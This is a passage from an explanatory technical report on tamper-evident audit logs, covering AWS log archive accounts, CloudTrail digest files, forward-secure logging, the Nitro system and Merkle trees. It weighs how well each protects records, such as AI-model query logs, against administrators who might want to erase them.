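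Personal data is a harder problem. Audit logs contain names and network addresses, and a log of AI prompts could contain much more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions including data that the law requires an organisation to keep. A company can't delete a file in compliance mode, even to meet a valid erasure claim.

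European regulators have considered a similar conflict in blockchains, which are shared ledgers designed to be very hard to change. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. heise's *Right to erasure* reports that the EDPB also advised organisations to consider erasure at the design stage, because deleting the data later may be difficult. In July 2026, the EDPB listed erasure and immutability among the recurring concerns in responses to its consultation (EDPB, 2026). Although the guidelines concern blockchains, a company planning a locked log in cloud storage faces the same choice about what to put in it.

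One answer is to encrypt personal data and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* calls data in this state "crypto-shredded". According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, the EDPB suggests destroying keys as one way to make data unidentifiable where deletion is not feasible. The company needs a separate key for each person, because destroying a key for the whole log would erase everyone's entries. Encryption alone is not enough, because encrypted data still counts as personal data under the GDPR, according to a summary of the guidelines by Privacy World (2025), a privacy law blog.

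When data is erased by destroying its encryption key, whoever controls the keys can make evidence unreadable. If userxyz's entries have their own key, an administrator with full rights who can destroy that key can erase the entries without breaking the lock. A company could require approval from someone outside the administrator's control before anyone destroys a key. It could also keep names and prompts out of the long-term log and store them separately for a shorter time. The log would then hold less personal data, but after that period an investigator might be unable to tell who sent a query or what it contained.

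## Log archives in a separate account, and logs the cloud provider keeps

A lock stops people from deleting log files, but anyone who gets into the account that holds the bucket can still hide files behind delete markers, change the settings for new files or stop the trail. AWS therefore advises customers to send their logs to a separate log archive account, which ordinary administrators cannot enter. This does not protect the logs from an administrator who governs the whole organisation. Cloud providers also keep some records that even this administrator cannot edit, but these mostly cover changes to how the cloud is set up.

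### An organisation-wide trail

In the usual set-up, someone first creates a bucket and an encryption key in the log archive account and allows CloudTrail to write to the bucket. According to AWS, that person then signs in to the management account and creates an organisation trail, which sends events from every account in the organisation to the bucket. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* explains that CloudTrail puts a copy of the trail in each member account, and that accounts that join later start logging automatically.

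Suppose userxyz works in a production account, which runs the software a company's customers use. If the organisation trail covers data events, CloudTrail puts the entry for userxyz's query in that account's folder in the archive.

AWS's *Security OU*, part of its reference design for security, calls for immutable storage that people reach only through "controlled, automated, and monitored mechanisms". If the customer manages the encryption key, a reader needs one permission to open a log file and another to use the key. Analysts should search the collected logs from a different account, set aside for security tools. AWS Config, a monitoring service, can raise an alert when someone changes the permissions on the archive.

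The organisation can also impose limits called service control policies. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that these apply to every user in a member account, including its root user. A company could use one to stop even the archive account's root user from changing the bucket's default lock.

Set-up mistakes can leave gaps in the archive. AWS runs its cloud in geographical Regions, and customers have to opt in to some of them. If a company bases its trail in an opt-in Region, member accounts that have not opted in to that Region send nothing to the archive. CloudTrail also creates the trail even if the bucket's access policy is wrong, so every account can list a trail while no logs arrive. The trail's status shows this failure to anyone who checks it.

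### An administrator of one production account

An administrator with every permission in the production account can see the organisation trail in a list, but AWS does not let them delete it, turn it off or change which events it logs. By default, they cannot read the log files either.

This works because the trail belongs to the management account and the bucket to the archive account. Permissions in the production account, even those of its root user, give no authority over either. The administrator can still stop the production account's own trails, but the organisation's trail keeps recording events. The organisation also decides whether its trail logs data events, so the administrator can't turn them off there to save money or hide a query.

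Nickolas Sharp shortened the retention period on the bucket that held Ubiquiti's CloudTrail logs. Keeping the logs in an archive account that he couldn't access would have prevented this. But Sharp administered the company's AWS cloud, so he might have had access to the archive too.

The production administrator may also be able to take the account out of the organisation. AWS then deletes the organisation trail from that account and stops adding its events to the archive, although the earlier log files remain. According to AWS, CloudTrail logs an action in the account that performs it, so when a member account left by itself, the entry appeared in its own log and not in the management account's.

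On 28 May 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the management account would automatically receive an event whenever an account joins or leaves. The event shows whether a departing account left voluntarily, was removed or was permanently closed. In organisations created through the AWS console after 10 July 2026, member accounts by default cannot leave or close themselves. AWS does not apply this rule to older organisations or to those created with its programming tools, so their administrators have to add it.

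A separate archive does little about false entries, because CloudTrail sends it an action taken under a colleague's credentials like any other.

### An administrator of the whole organisation

An administrator with full rights controls the production account, the archive account and the management account above them. When an organisation creates a member account, AWS automatically adds a role, a set of permissions that a user can temporarily take on. AWS states that this role has full administrative permissions in the member account and that the management account can use it. The people who run the organisation therefore have access to any archive account created in the usual way.

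AWS creates new member accounts without root credentials, which removes one way for an intruder to get in but leaves the role in place. An organisation could delete the role from its archive account, but the full-rights administrator has root access there by definition and could restore it.

Service control policies do not help, because they don't apply to the management account. A user there can also disable this whole type of policy, which detaches every such policy in the organisation, and enabling the type again does not reattach them. CloudTrail logs these actions, but the administrator can still turn off the organisation trail, enter the archive and delete any file that has no strict lock.

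The archive still reduces the number of people who can do this from perhaps dozens of account administrators to the few who run the organisation. However, an administrator with full rights over the organisation can change the settings that separate the accounts. AWS advises customers who use its organisation feature to enrol the archive account in the organisation, which makes logs easier to collect but puts the archive under that administrator's control.

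Files locked in compliance mode survive all of this unless the administrator closes the archive account.

### Closing the archive account

A user in the management account with the right permission can close a member account. The member account's own root user can also close it, unless a policy forbids this. AWS suggests protecting important accounts with a policy that stops users in the management account from closing them, but presents this as protection against accidental closure. The policy applies only to the users or roles it is attached to, and an administrator with full rights can detach it.

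According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, AWS also limits how many accounts an organisation can close in 30 days to 250 or 20% of the total, whichever is higher, up to 1,000. This might slow down someone trying to close a very large organisation's accounts, but it does not protect a single archive account.

Suppose the archive holds the file with userxyz's query, locked in compliance mode until 30 May 2027, and an administrator with full rights closes the account on 1 June 2026.

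| Date | What happens to the file | What a checker can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | It becomes unavailable within minutes or hours | Entries for the request and its completion in the management account's Event history |
| 1 June to 30 August | It still exists, but nobody can read it unless AWS reopens the account | The same entries, and a "CLOSED" label beside the account's name |
| About 30 August | AWS deletes it, nine months before the lock would have ended | A new event for the permanent closure; the June entries expire |
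| About 28 November | It no longer exists | The permanent closure event expires too |

The destruction is slow because AWS gives customers 90 days to change their minds. During that period, users can sign in to the closed account only to see past bills, use the account settings or contact AWS Support. Support can reopen the account if the customer pays any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. An outside auditor with no login would probably have to persuade someone at the company to request the reopening, or ask a court to intervene.

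The closure also leaves clear evidence of who was responsible. AWS's sample entry for a request to close an account includes the caller's role, the time, the network address and the number of the account to be closed. AWS also emails the root user's address for the closed account. The event in late August records how and when the account left the organisation, but AWS does not list the person who closed it among the event's contents. A checker who first looks in September might therefore learn that the archive has gone but not who destroyed it.

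In the AWS forum thread *more details needed about terminated AWS account*, the owner of a closed account asked who had closed it and when. A respondent suggested looking for the closure event in the management account's CloudTrail. More than 90 days had passed since the closure, so Event history would no longer have contained the event, and the answer depended on whether a trail had saved a copy.

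In the example, the organisation's own trail may not have saved a record of the closure, because it delivers to the archive that has just closed and the entry could still be on its way. CloudTrail retries delivery to an unreachable bucket for 30 days, but after that the event would exist only in Event history. The same would be true of later management events from every other account in the organisation, because they were all going to the same bucket. Event history would not include those accounts' data events.

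AWS customers can set an alarm for accounts that leave the organisation, but the event for a closed account comes only when AWS has permanently closed it and the files are gone. To notice in time, they also need an alarm on the original request to close the account. The security company Elastic supplies a rule for this, *AWS Account Closed*, which searches a customer's CloudTrail logs every five minutes. Someone outside the administrator's control who receives the alert has almost three months to act, but if it goes only to the administrator's team, the administrator may be able to switch it off first.

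The deletions at Opexus took less than an hour, whereas an administrator who closes an archive account has to wait 90 days before its logs are deleted, with their name on the request throughout. This is much stronger protection than an ordinary bucket offers, but the logs will still be lost unless someone checks and can get the account reopened in time.

AWS is releasing a new set-up to a limited number of customers. In this set-up, AWS applies a policy that forbids users in a project from closing the project's account, and the customer cannot change the policy.

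### An archive with a different owner

A company can also send its logs to an account in an unrelated organisation, such as one owned by an audit firm. CloudTrail can deliver to a bucket in another account if that bucket's policy allows it. The company's full-rights administrator then has no role in the archive account and cannot close it, and the company's service control policies do not affect the audit firm's users.

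This changes the answers to the first two of the five questions. The administrator cannot alter or delete old entries, even if the files have no lock. A lock is still worthwhile because the audit firm has administrators too, and one of them could delete the files by mistake or be paid to delete them. With compliance mode, that person would have to close the audit firm's archive account and wait 90 days for the files to be deleted.

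The audit firm also needs to own the encryption key, or the company's administrator could still make the archive unreadable.

The administrator can still stop new entries, because the trail remains in the company's organisation. If all the logs stop, an attentive audit firm should notice within hours, since a busy company produces management events all day. CloudTrail's hourly digest files make such a gap easier to interpret, because they show whether there were any logs to deliver. But if the administrator turned off only the data events, management events would keep arriving, and the firm might not realise that queries such as userxyz's were missing. The firm would need to know what the trail was supposed to cover and check the trail for changes.

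The company gives up some privacy in return. Log files show employees' names, network addresses and how the company's systems are arranged, and the audit firm could read all of this or lose it in a breach. The firm also may not be fully independent. A full-rights administrator is defined as having no control over outside parties, but a real company chooses and pays its auditor.

### Records that the provider keeps

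A cloud provider is also an outside party, and it keeps some records even if the customer doesn't set up an archive. On AWS, these records are called the Event history, and even an administrator with full rights cannot edit them.

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, the event history includes some events that a customer can leave out of a trail, such as those from AWS's key management service. A request to delete the key to an encrypted log therefore stays in the event history well after the waiting period ends and AWS deletes the key.

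Event history is awkward for investigators, though. Each search covers one account and one Region, so someone investigating a large organisation has to repeat it many times. Events about the organisation itself, including account closures, appear only in the US East (N. Virginia) Region, so an investigator who searched only other Regions could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. Once an account is closed, users can no longer open AWS services there, so they cannot view its Event history.

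The 90-day limit is a more serious weakness, since an investigation like the one at Ubiquiti can easily take longer. AWS warns that Event history is not a permanent record and tells customers who want one to create a trail.

Google's closest equivalent is its Admin Activity logs. Google Cloud writes them even if a customer disables its logging API. It stores them in the project where the activity took place, and customers cannot prevent this or change the rule that sends them there. Google is usually said to keep these logs for 400 days, although its overview doesn't state the period and refers readers to a separate page on quotas and limits. At 400 days, entries from December 2020, when Sharp stole Ubiquiti's data, would have lasted into early 2022.

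Google is less strict about its Policy Denied logs, which record requests that it refused because they broke a security policy. Customers cannot stop Google from generating these entries, but they can use a filter to keep them out of storage. An administrator could therefore discard evidence of refused requests, but not the record of successful configuration changes.

By default, neither provider logs much beyond changes to settings. If an administrator with full rights opens a colleague's files without changing any settings, the default logs may have no record of it.

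### Prompts and responses on Amazon Bedrock

Queries to AI models on Bedrock are partly an exception. AWS classes ordinary queries through the older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, as management events, so they appear in Event history. But it classes calls to Bedrock's agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, as data events, along with some other calls, including those that stream data in both directions. CloudTrail does not log these data events by default.

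None of these entries includes the conversation. To keep prompts and answers, a customer has to turn on a separate feature, model invocation logging. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this feature is disabled by default. Once someone enables it, Bedrock records the caller's identity, the model, the full request and the full response. It stores any request or response larger than 100 KB as a separate file, with a reference in the log entry. The customer also chooses which kinds of data to log, such as text, images or video, so an enabled log can still omit some of what passes through the model.

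Invocation logging works only for calls through the older endpoint. Userxyz sent the query through the newer one, bedrock-mantle, so the prompt and the answer would be missing even if the company had turned it on. A company that moves to the newer endpoint can restore the basic CloudTrail entries by turning on data events, but this does not restore the prompts, which the company would have to record in its own software.

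Customers also configure invocation logging separately in each account and Region, and Bedrock delivers the logs only to a destination in the same account and Region, not straight to the log archive account. Prompts from a production account therefore start out in a store that that account's administrator may control. The company can copy them to the archive afterwards, but until it does, they lack the protection that the archive gives CloudTrail's entries.

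Anyone with the right permission in the account can turn invocation logging off or send the logs somewhere else. An organisation can use a service control policy to deny its production administrators that permission, but a full-rights administrator can remove the policy. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a rule that detects either change. AWS should also record these configuration changes as management events and keep the records for 90 days. An auditor who looks within that period can find out who turned off the logging and when, but not what anyone asked the model afterwards.

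## Hash-chained logs: CloudTrail digest files and forward-secure logging

Locks and separate accounts protect a log by keeping people away from its files. If someone gets in anyway, a hash chain can reveal a change to any old entry. But an administrator with full rights can recalculate the whole chain, so the checker also needs a hash or a signing key out of the administrator's reach.

### A chain of five entries

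The rule for building the chain is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || x(i))

Here x(i) is entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value for h(0), often all zeros.

Suppose a log has five entries and an administrator edits the third so that userxyz's query seems to come from a colleague, userabc. The table shows each hash before and after the edit, using four made-up characters in place of the usual 64.

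| i | Entry x(i) | Original h(i) | h(i) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30, userabc signs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:31, userxyz signs in | b402 | b402 |
| 3 | 14:32, userxyz queries a model (edited to userabc) | 19fa | 5d83 |
| 4 | 14:35, userabc opens a file | e6c7 | 0a4b |
| 5 | 14:40, userxyz signs out | 83d5 | f21c |

The first two hashes stay the same because the edit comes after them. The last two change even though nobody touched their entries, because each depends on the hash before it.

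If the administrator edits the entry but not the stored hashes, a checker who recalculates the chain gets 5d83 where the log has 19fa, and knows that the first mismatch is at the third entry. Replacing that hash only moves the mismatch to the fourth. But anyone can run SHA-256, so the administrator can recalculate and replace all three hashes. The log is then consistent, and a checker who has only the log cannot detect the edit.

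A checker who saved 83d5 somewhere else before the edit will see that the log now ends in f21c. The saved hash covers all five entries, but it doesn't show which entry changed or what that entry used to contain. A hash like this is called a checkpoint when the log's operator signs it. A hash saved too early won't expose the edit. For example, b402, from just after the second entry, still matches the edited log.

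### Cutting off the end

An administrator who deletes the fourth and fifth entries, along with their hashes, doesn't have to recalculate any hashes. The three remaining entries form a valid chain, just like a log in which nothing happened after 14:32. The saved copy of 83d5 exposes the deletion too, because no entry in the shortened log has that hash. If the checker also saved the number of entries, they know two are missing.

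Entries written after the last saved hash have no such protection. If a hash is saved outside the administrator's control once a day, the administrator can delete up to a day's entries without detection.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, acknowledge this limit in their own software. BioFirewall screens plans for editing human genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. In the current release, the same administrators control both the log and the program that verifies it. Ali and colleagues write that someone with that control can cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. In their words, the chain detects "accidental corruption and unprivileged tampering but not a privileged rewrite".

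BioFirewall can mix a secret key into the chain, which stops someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. An administrator with full rights could normally get the key too, so catching them requires publishing the latest hash outside the organisation, for example in a store that a second party holds. BioFirewall can send its hashes to such a store, but its developers don't run one.

Plain chains are also slow to check, because the checker has to follow them link by link. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events could take an 800 MB trace, compared with about 3 KB in their own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree. A log that is slow to audit will probably be audited less often.

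### CloudTrail's digest files

CloudTrail offers a hash chain as an option called log file integrity validation. Once a customer turns it on, CloudTrail delivers a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the digest lists each log file delivered in the past hour and its SHA-256 hash. It also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest, which link the digests into a chain.

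AWS then signs the digest. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains that the signature covers the digest's end time, its location in S3, its hash and the previous digest's signature. AWS uses a different private key in each Region, and customers can download only the matching public keys. The main advantage over BioFirewall's log is that an administrator with full rights can recalculate every hash in a CloudTrail chain but can't produce AWS's signature on the result.

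Suppose CloudTrail delivered the file containing userxyz's query at 14:37 on 30 May 2026, and the digest for that hour lists it. AWS provides a command that checks the files in a bucket against their digests, working backwards from the newest digest. The table shows the command's results after different kinds of interference.

| Change to the bucket | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the log file | The file's hash doesn't match the digest |
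| Someone deletes the log file | File not found |
| Someone edits the digest to match an edited log file | The digest's signature fails |
| Someone deletes the digest | Digest not found, with the period that can't be checked |
| Someone adds an invented log file | No error, because no digest lists the file |

The gap in the last row is in the command, not the digests. The command checks only files that a digest lists, so a reader who opens the invented file directly could still believe it. AWS suggests running the command in its detailed mode and looking for the file in the output. If the file isn't there, CloudTrail didn't deliver it.

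Digests also work well with retention locks. If an administrator uploads an edited version alongside a locked original, an auditor can use the hash in the digest to identify which one CloudTrail delivered. If the lock expires and someone deletes the original, the auditor can still use the digest to detect the edited copy, but not to recover the original.

### Empty hours and restarts

CloudTrail delivers a signed digest even for an hour with no log files. A quiet afternoon therefore produces a run of signed digests with empty lists, whereas in the plain chain of five entries it looked the same as a log that stopped at 14:32. If digests are missing, either delivery failed, or someone turned off logging or deleted the digests.

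An empty digest shows that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour, but activity may still have occurred. With data events off, a user could spend the hour querying a model through the newer Bedrock endpoint, and AWS would still sign an empty digest.

A customer can also stop the digests. AWS gives the example of someone who turns validation on at noon on 1 January, off at noon on 2 January, and on again at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files it delivers during the eight days validation is off, and does not create them later. Digests also stop if someone stops or deletes the trail, but then the trail produces no new log files either.

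When validation resumes, CloudTrail starts a new chain, and the fields that normally describe the previous digest are null in its first digest. AWS signs this digest like any other, so it passes the check. Someone who follows the chain back to this digest has to find out whether the trail was new at that point or someone had restarted it. The Event history should contain the answer, but only for 90 days.

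It is harder to establish where a stopped chain ends. CloudTrail delivers a final digest after someone stops a trail, but AWS describes no field that marks it as final. If the last few digests and their log files were missing, the rest would still form a valid chain, so the checker would need another record of when the trail was stopped.

The chain can look broken for a while without any tampering, because a mistake in the bucket's access policy or a fault at AWS can delay digests, and CloudTrail may later deliver them out of order. If CloudTrail processes some log files late, it issues a separate "backfill" digest to cover them. An organisation that treats every break as an attack will get false alarms, but if it gets used to ignoring breaks, it may miss a real attack.

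### Reading a validation result

AWS publishes a sample result from a check of 23 hourly digests, from the evening of 31 August 2015 to the evening of 1 September. In the sample, 22 digests and all 63 log files were valid. The remaining digest, for the hour ending at 10:17 on 1 September, failed signature verification.

The summary doesn't show that all the logs were intact, though someone skimming it might conclude that only digest data was damaged. The check can't validate log files listed in a failed digest, so the 63 must all come from the other 22 hours. There may have been more log files in the hour before 10:17, but the summary doesn't count them. AWS's documentation says that "no assertions can be made" about the activity in log files listed in a failed digest.

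The sample therefore shows only that 63 files are exactly as CloudTrail delivered them and that one hour is unaccounted for. The failed signature doesn't show whether someone edited the digest or a fault damaged it. A result of 63 valid files out of 63 would not help an auditor looking for something that happened at 9:45 that morning.

The command still validated the digest for the previous hour, which has its own signature from AWS. It would take many failed digests to cast doubt on the whole log.

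A check also covers only one Region, and for an organisation's trail only one account, so a company with 40 accounts in three Regions needs 120 clean results. AWS's command works only on files in their original location. An audit firm must write its own tool to check copies, and to work offline it must save AWS's public keys beforehand. It must also save the newest digest's signature separately, because AWS stores that signature in the S3 file's metadata, not in its contents.

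### Keys that change after every entry

CloudTrail's digests are hard to forge because AWS, not the customer's administrator, holds the signing key. A company's own server often has to protect its log by itself, so the key is in the server's memory, where anyone who takes over the server can find it.

In the 1990s the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key continually. The server derives each new key from the last one with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then erases the old key. This gives the log forward integrity, which means someone who takes over the server can't change entries from before the takeover without being detected.

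Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined this idea with a hash chain and with encryption, so that an intruder can't read the old entries either. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure. The server begins by agreeing on a secret starting key, k(1), with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it then does the following:

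1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from k(i).
2. It adds the encrypted entry to the hash chain.
3. It uses k(i) to calculate a tag for the newest hash. The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), which works like a signature except that the same secret key both makes and checks it.
4. It calculates k(i+1) = H(k(i)) and overwrites k(i).

Suppose an intruder takes over the server after the fifth entry. The only key in memory is k(6). The intruder would need k(3) to make a matching tag for an altered third entry, and getting k(3) from k(6) would mean reversing the hash function three times. The trusted machine still has k(1), so it can calculate every later key and check every tag.

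This design also detects truncation. A finished log must end with a closing entry, which needs a tag like any other. If the intruder cuts the log back to three entries, they must add a closing entry as the fourth, and its tag requires k(4), which no longer exists. Deleting the whole log is also detectable, because the trusted machine has known from the start that there should be one.

Schneier and Kelsey say at the beginning of their paper that once an intruder controls a server, no cryptography can stop the intruder from making it log whatever they want or from deleting entries. To prevent deletion, they recommend a write-once disk or a paper printout, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. They add that a server with a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine should send each entry there immediately, and then it doesn't need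 their scheme.

### Someone who had full rights from the start

Forward integrity assumes that the logger is honest until someone takes it over or, as Crosby and Wallach describe it, until it fails. This assumption fits an outsider who steals an administrator's password on Tuesday, because by then the server has erased Monday's keys.

Forward-secure logging doesn't protect against an administrator who already controlled the server when logging began. That person could have kept a copy of the first key, k(1), and derived all the later keys from it, or changed the logging software so that it never erased old keys. Nobody checking the log afterwards could detect entries forged with those keys, because their tags would be correct.

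Nickolas Sharp was already an administrator of Ubiquiti's cloud when he stole its data, so forward integrity on a server he ran would have given investigators little assurance. It might have helped if the thief had been an outsider with a stolen password, as Sharp later falsely told journalists.

The design could still work against a long-standing administrator if the keys were in hardware that the administrator couldn't open. Schneier and Kelsey had such devices in mind, including smart cards used as electronic wallets, where the card's owner doesn't own the secrets inside it. But then the protection comes from the hardware and whoever controls it, much as CloudTrail's comes from AWS.

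### Nitro

Changing keys takes processor time, and a busy server can produce entries faster than it can protect them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system built to address this problem. Nitro records Linux system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) for actions such as opening a file. It runs inside the kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for adding small programs to the kernel without rebuilding it.

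Nitro's threat model is an intruder who breaks into a server, works up to root access, and then wants to erase the log entries that recorded the break-in. Earlier researchers had shown that the interval between the last step of the break-in and full control is too short to hand the entries to an ordinary program for signing, so Nitro signs each one in the kernel as soon as it appears. The model assumes that the intruder can't read the kernel's secrets before getting root access, that nobody can recover a key once the kernel has overwritten it, and that the server regularly sends its logs to a trusted machine.

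Zhao and colleagues define security as a game. An attacker picks a list of log entries, and the system tags them with keys the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker then receives everything an intruder would find at the moment of takeover, including the current key and the tags. The attacker wins by producing a log that changes or omits at least one original entry, along with a tag that the auditor will accept. Adding false entries after the originals doesn't count, because no system of this type can prevent it.

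The proof shows that an attacker can win only by breaking the function that makes the tags and keys or by guessing a tag. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a single guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being correct.

An older system, KennyLoggings, always loses this game because it stores a readable tag with each entry. If an intruder cuts a log of five entries back to three, the correct tag for the three-entry log is already in storage.

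Nitro keeps one running tag in memory for all the entries so far and occasionally saves a copy of it to storage. It encrypts each copy with a value that it then erases, so the intruder can't turn the copy back into a usable tag. The auditor, who knows the starting secret, can recalculate the saved copies and find the last one that matches, and every entry up to that point is genuine. QuickLog2, another earlier system, has a single tag for the whole log, so a failed check doesn't show where the tampering begins.

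Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better on more ordinary tasks such as web browsing. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored, and few companies would leave it on at the upper end of that range.

### Entries that disappear under load

The same tests measured how many entries each system lost. The researchers repeated each test 30 times on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores. The table gives the average share of log data lost in three of the seven stress tests.

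| System | Tamper-evident | Compiling the Linux kernel | Simulated mail server | "rdwr" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 9.8% | 35.7% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

QuickLog2 alone accounts for the 31% to 98% range of data loss that Zhao and colleagues report for other logging systems in their introduction. They also attribute losses of up to 98% to KennyLoggings, which they didn't test. eAudit, which has no protection against tampering, lost less than 5% in every test. It lost far more when the researchers added Nitro's signing method without redesigning the rest of the system.

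These tests load a server much more heavily than most normal work does, so everyday losses should be smaller. But they show that a system that is very good at detecting altered entries can still be very bad at keeping entries. If losses were spread evenly, the record of any particular action in QuickLog2's worst test would have had about a 1 in 50 chance of surviving.

For an investigator, a lost entry is as bad as a deleted one, and it may be harder to notice. If a logger drops an entry before signing it, the tags cover only the remaining entries, and the check succeeds. If it drops the entry after signing, the check fails, but the auditor can't tell whether overload or tampering caused it, so someone accused of deleting records could plausibly blame a busy server. A logger should therefore at least count the entries it drops and include the count in the signed log.

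A variant called Nitro-R removes near-duplicate entries, such as repeated reads of the same file, before signing. This cut redundant entries by about 88% in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version for banks, government and other places that need more complete logs. Neither version can stop an intruder with root access from wiping the disk or protect against an administrator who had root access from the beginning.

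### When the cryptography gets old

An auditor may need to check a log many years after it was written, when its cryptography may be weaker. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 as a hash function for their logs. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

How much this damages old evidence depends on how the hash function has failed. Being able to find two files that share a hash doesn't help someone replace an honest entry from years ago, because they would have to match an existing hash, which is much harder.

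A broken signature scheme is worse for a log like CloudTrail's. Anyone who could forge AWS's signatures could edit a log file from 2026, write a new digest with a 2026 date and re-sign every digest after it. A checker who had only the bucket couldn't distinguish the forged digests from genuine ones. AWS uses many keys, and in its sample each one is valid for 30 days. That limits the damage from a stolen key, but a flaw in the signature scheme would affect them all.

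Renewed timestamps can keep old signatures useful. Suppose that in 2027, while forging the signatures is still infeasible, a company sends its 2026 digests and their signatures to an independent timestamping service. The service uses a newer method to sign a statement that it received exactly those data on that date. If someone learns to forge the old signatures in 2032, the company can show that its own already existed in 2027. Before the newer method weakens, the company gets another timestamp that covers the digests, the signatures and the first timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the service has to hash the log files again with a better one, because a timestamp on the old hashes would be only as reliable as those hashes.

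This became a more practical concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

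The statement doesn't name the affected methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings. Prince advised people to assume that the findings affect anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. AWS signs CloudTrail digests with RSA, so if Prince is right, the weakness affects the signatures that stop a full-rights administrator from rewriting the chain.

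The statement doesn't show that anyone can forge a digest today. It also gives no reason to doubt SHA-256, so a saved hash is as good a check on a log as before. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and a log that has to be convincing in 2036 must withstand the improved attacks.

Newer methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected, but a company that renews its timestamps should expect to do so more than once.

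A renewed timestamp is convincing only if it dates from before anyone could forge the old signature, and the public may never learn when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries, and a hostile government that found the same weakness would presumably keep it secret. A company that relies on CloudTrail's digests therefore has good reason to timestamp them now. It could also give a copy of each new digest to an outside party, such as its audit firm. If the firm's copy of a 2026 digest differs from the one in the company's bucket, someone has changed one of them, and this check works even if RSA signatures can be forged.

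## Transparency logs: Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

An audit firm that holds a copy of a log's latest hash can expose a later edit, even one by an administrator who controls the log and its signing key. Transparency logs make this check routine by requiring the operator to keep proving to outsiders that it has only added entries. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to verify websites' identities. Browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, which gives people a strong reason to log every certificate.

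### A log with an untrusted operator

Crosby and Wallach divided a logging system into three roles. Clients create events and send them to a logger, which adds them to the log and signs a checkpoint after each one. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that the log is intact. At least one auditor has to be incorruptible, but nobody has to trust the logger. Their slides list a malicious administrator among the attackers considered. Unlike forward integrity, their design also covers an administrator who was dishonest from the start.

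Crosby and Wallach trust a client only while it is adding an event. For example, userxyz's program might report a query correctly at 14:32, and userxyz might then persuade the log's administrator to remove it at 15:00. The client therefore has to pass each checkpoint to the auditors as soon as it gets one. If the administrator then removes the query, the log will no longer match a checkpoint that an auditor already holds.

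Auditors can find such a contradiction without reading the whole log. They can ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log, or a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. But they have to ask often, or an administrator could roll the log back to an earlier point and continue it with different entries.

### A tree of seven entries

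Both proofs are short because the logger arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes pairs of those, until a single hash is left. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, give the exact rules:

- Hash of one entry: H(0x00 || entry)
- Hash of two neighbouring hashes: H(0x01 || left || right)

The log puts the byte 0x00 before an entry and 0x01 before a pair of hashes when it hashes them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total. With seven entries, four go on the left and three on the right.

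Suppose the log from the hash chain example has grown from five entries to seven. The third is still userxyz's query at 14:32.

| Hash | Inputs | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| h(1), h(2), ... h(7) | One entry each | One each |
| h(1–2) | h(1) and h(2) | 1 and 2 |
| h(3–4) | h(3) and h(4) | 3 and 4 |
| h(5–6) | h(5) and h(6) | 5 and 6 |
| h(1–4) | h(1–2) and h(3–4) | 1 to 4 |
| h(5–7) | h(5–6) and h(7) | 5 to 7 |
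| Root of 7 | h(1–4) and h(5–7) | All seven |

The logger signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint, called a "signed tree head" in Certificate Transparency.

Suppose an auditor has the checkpoint for seven entries and wants to know whether userxyz's query is in the log. The logger sends the entry and three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–7). The auditor then does the following:

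1. Hash the entry to get h(3).
2. Combine h(3) with h(4) to get h(3–4).
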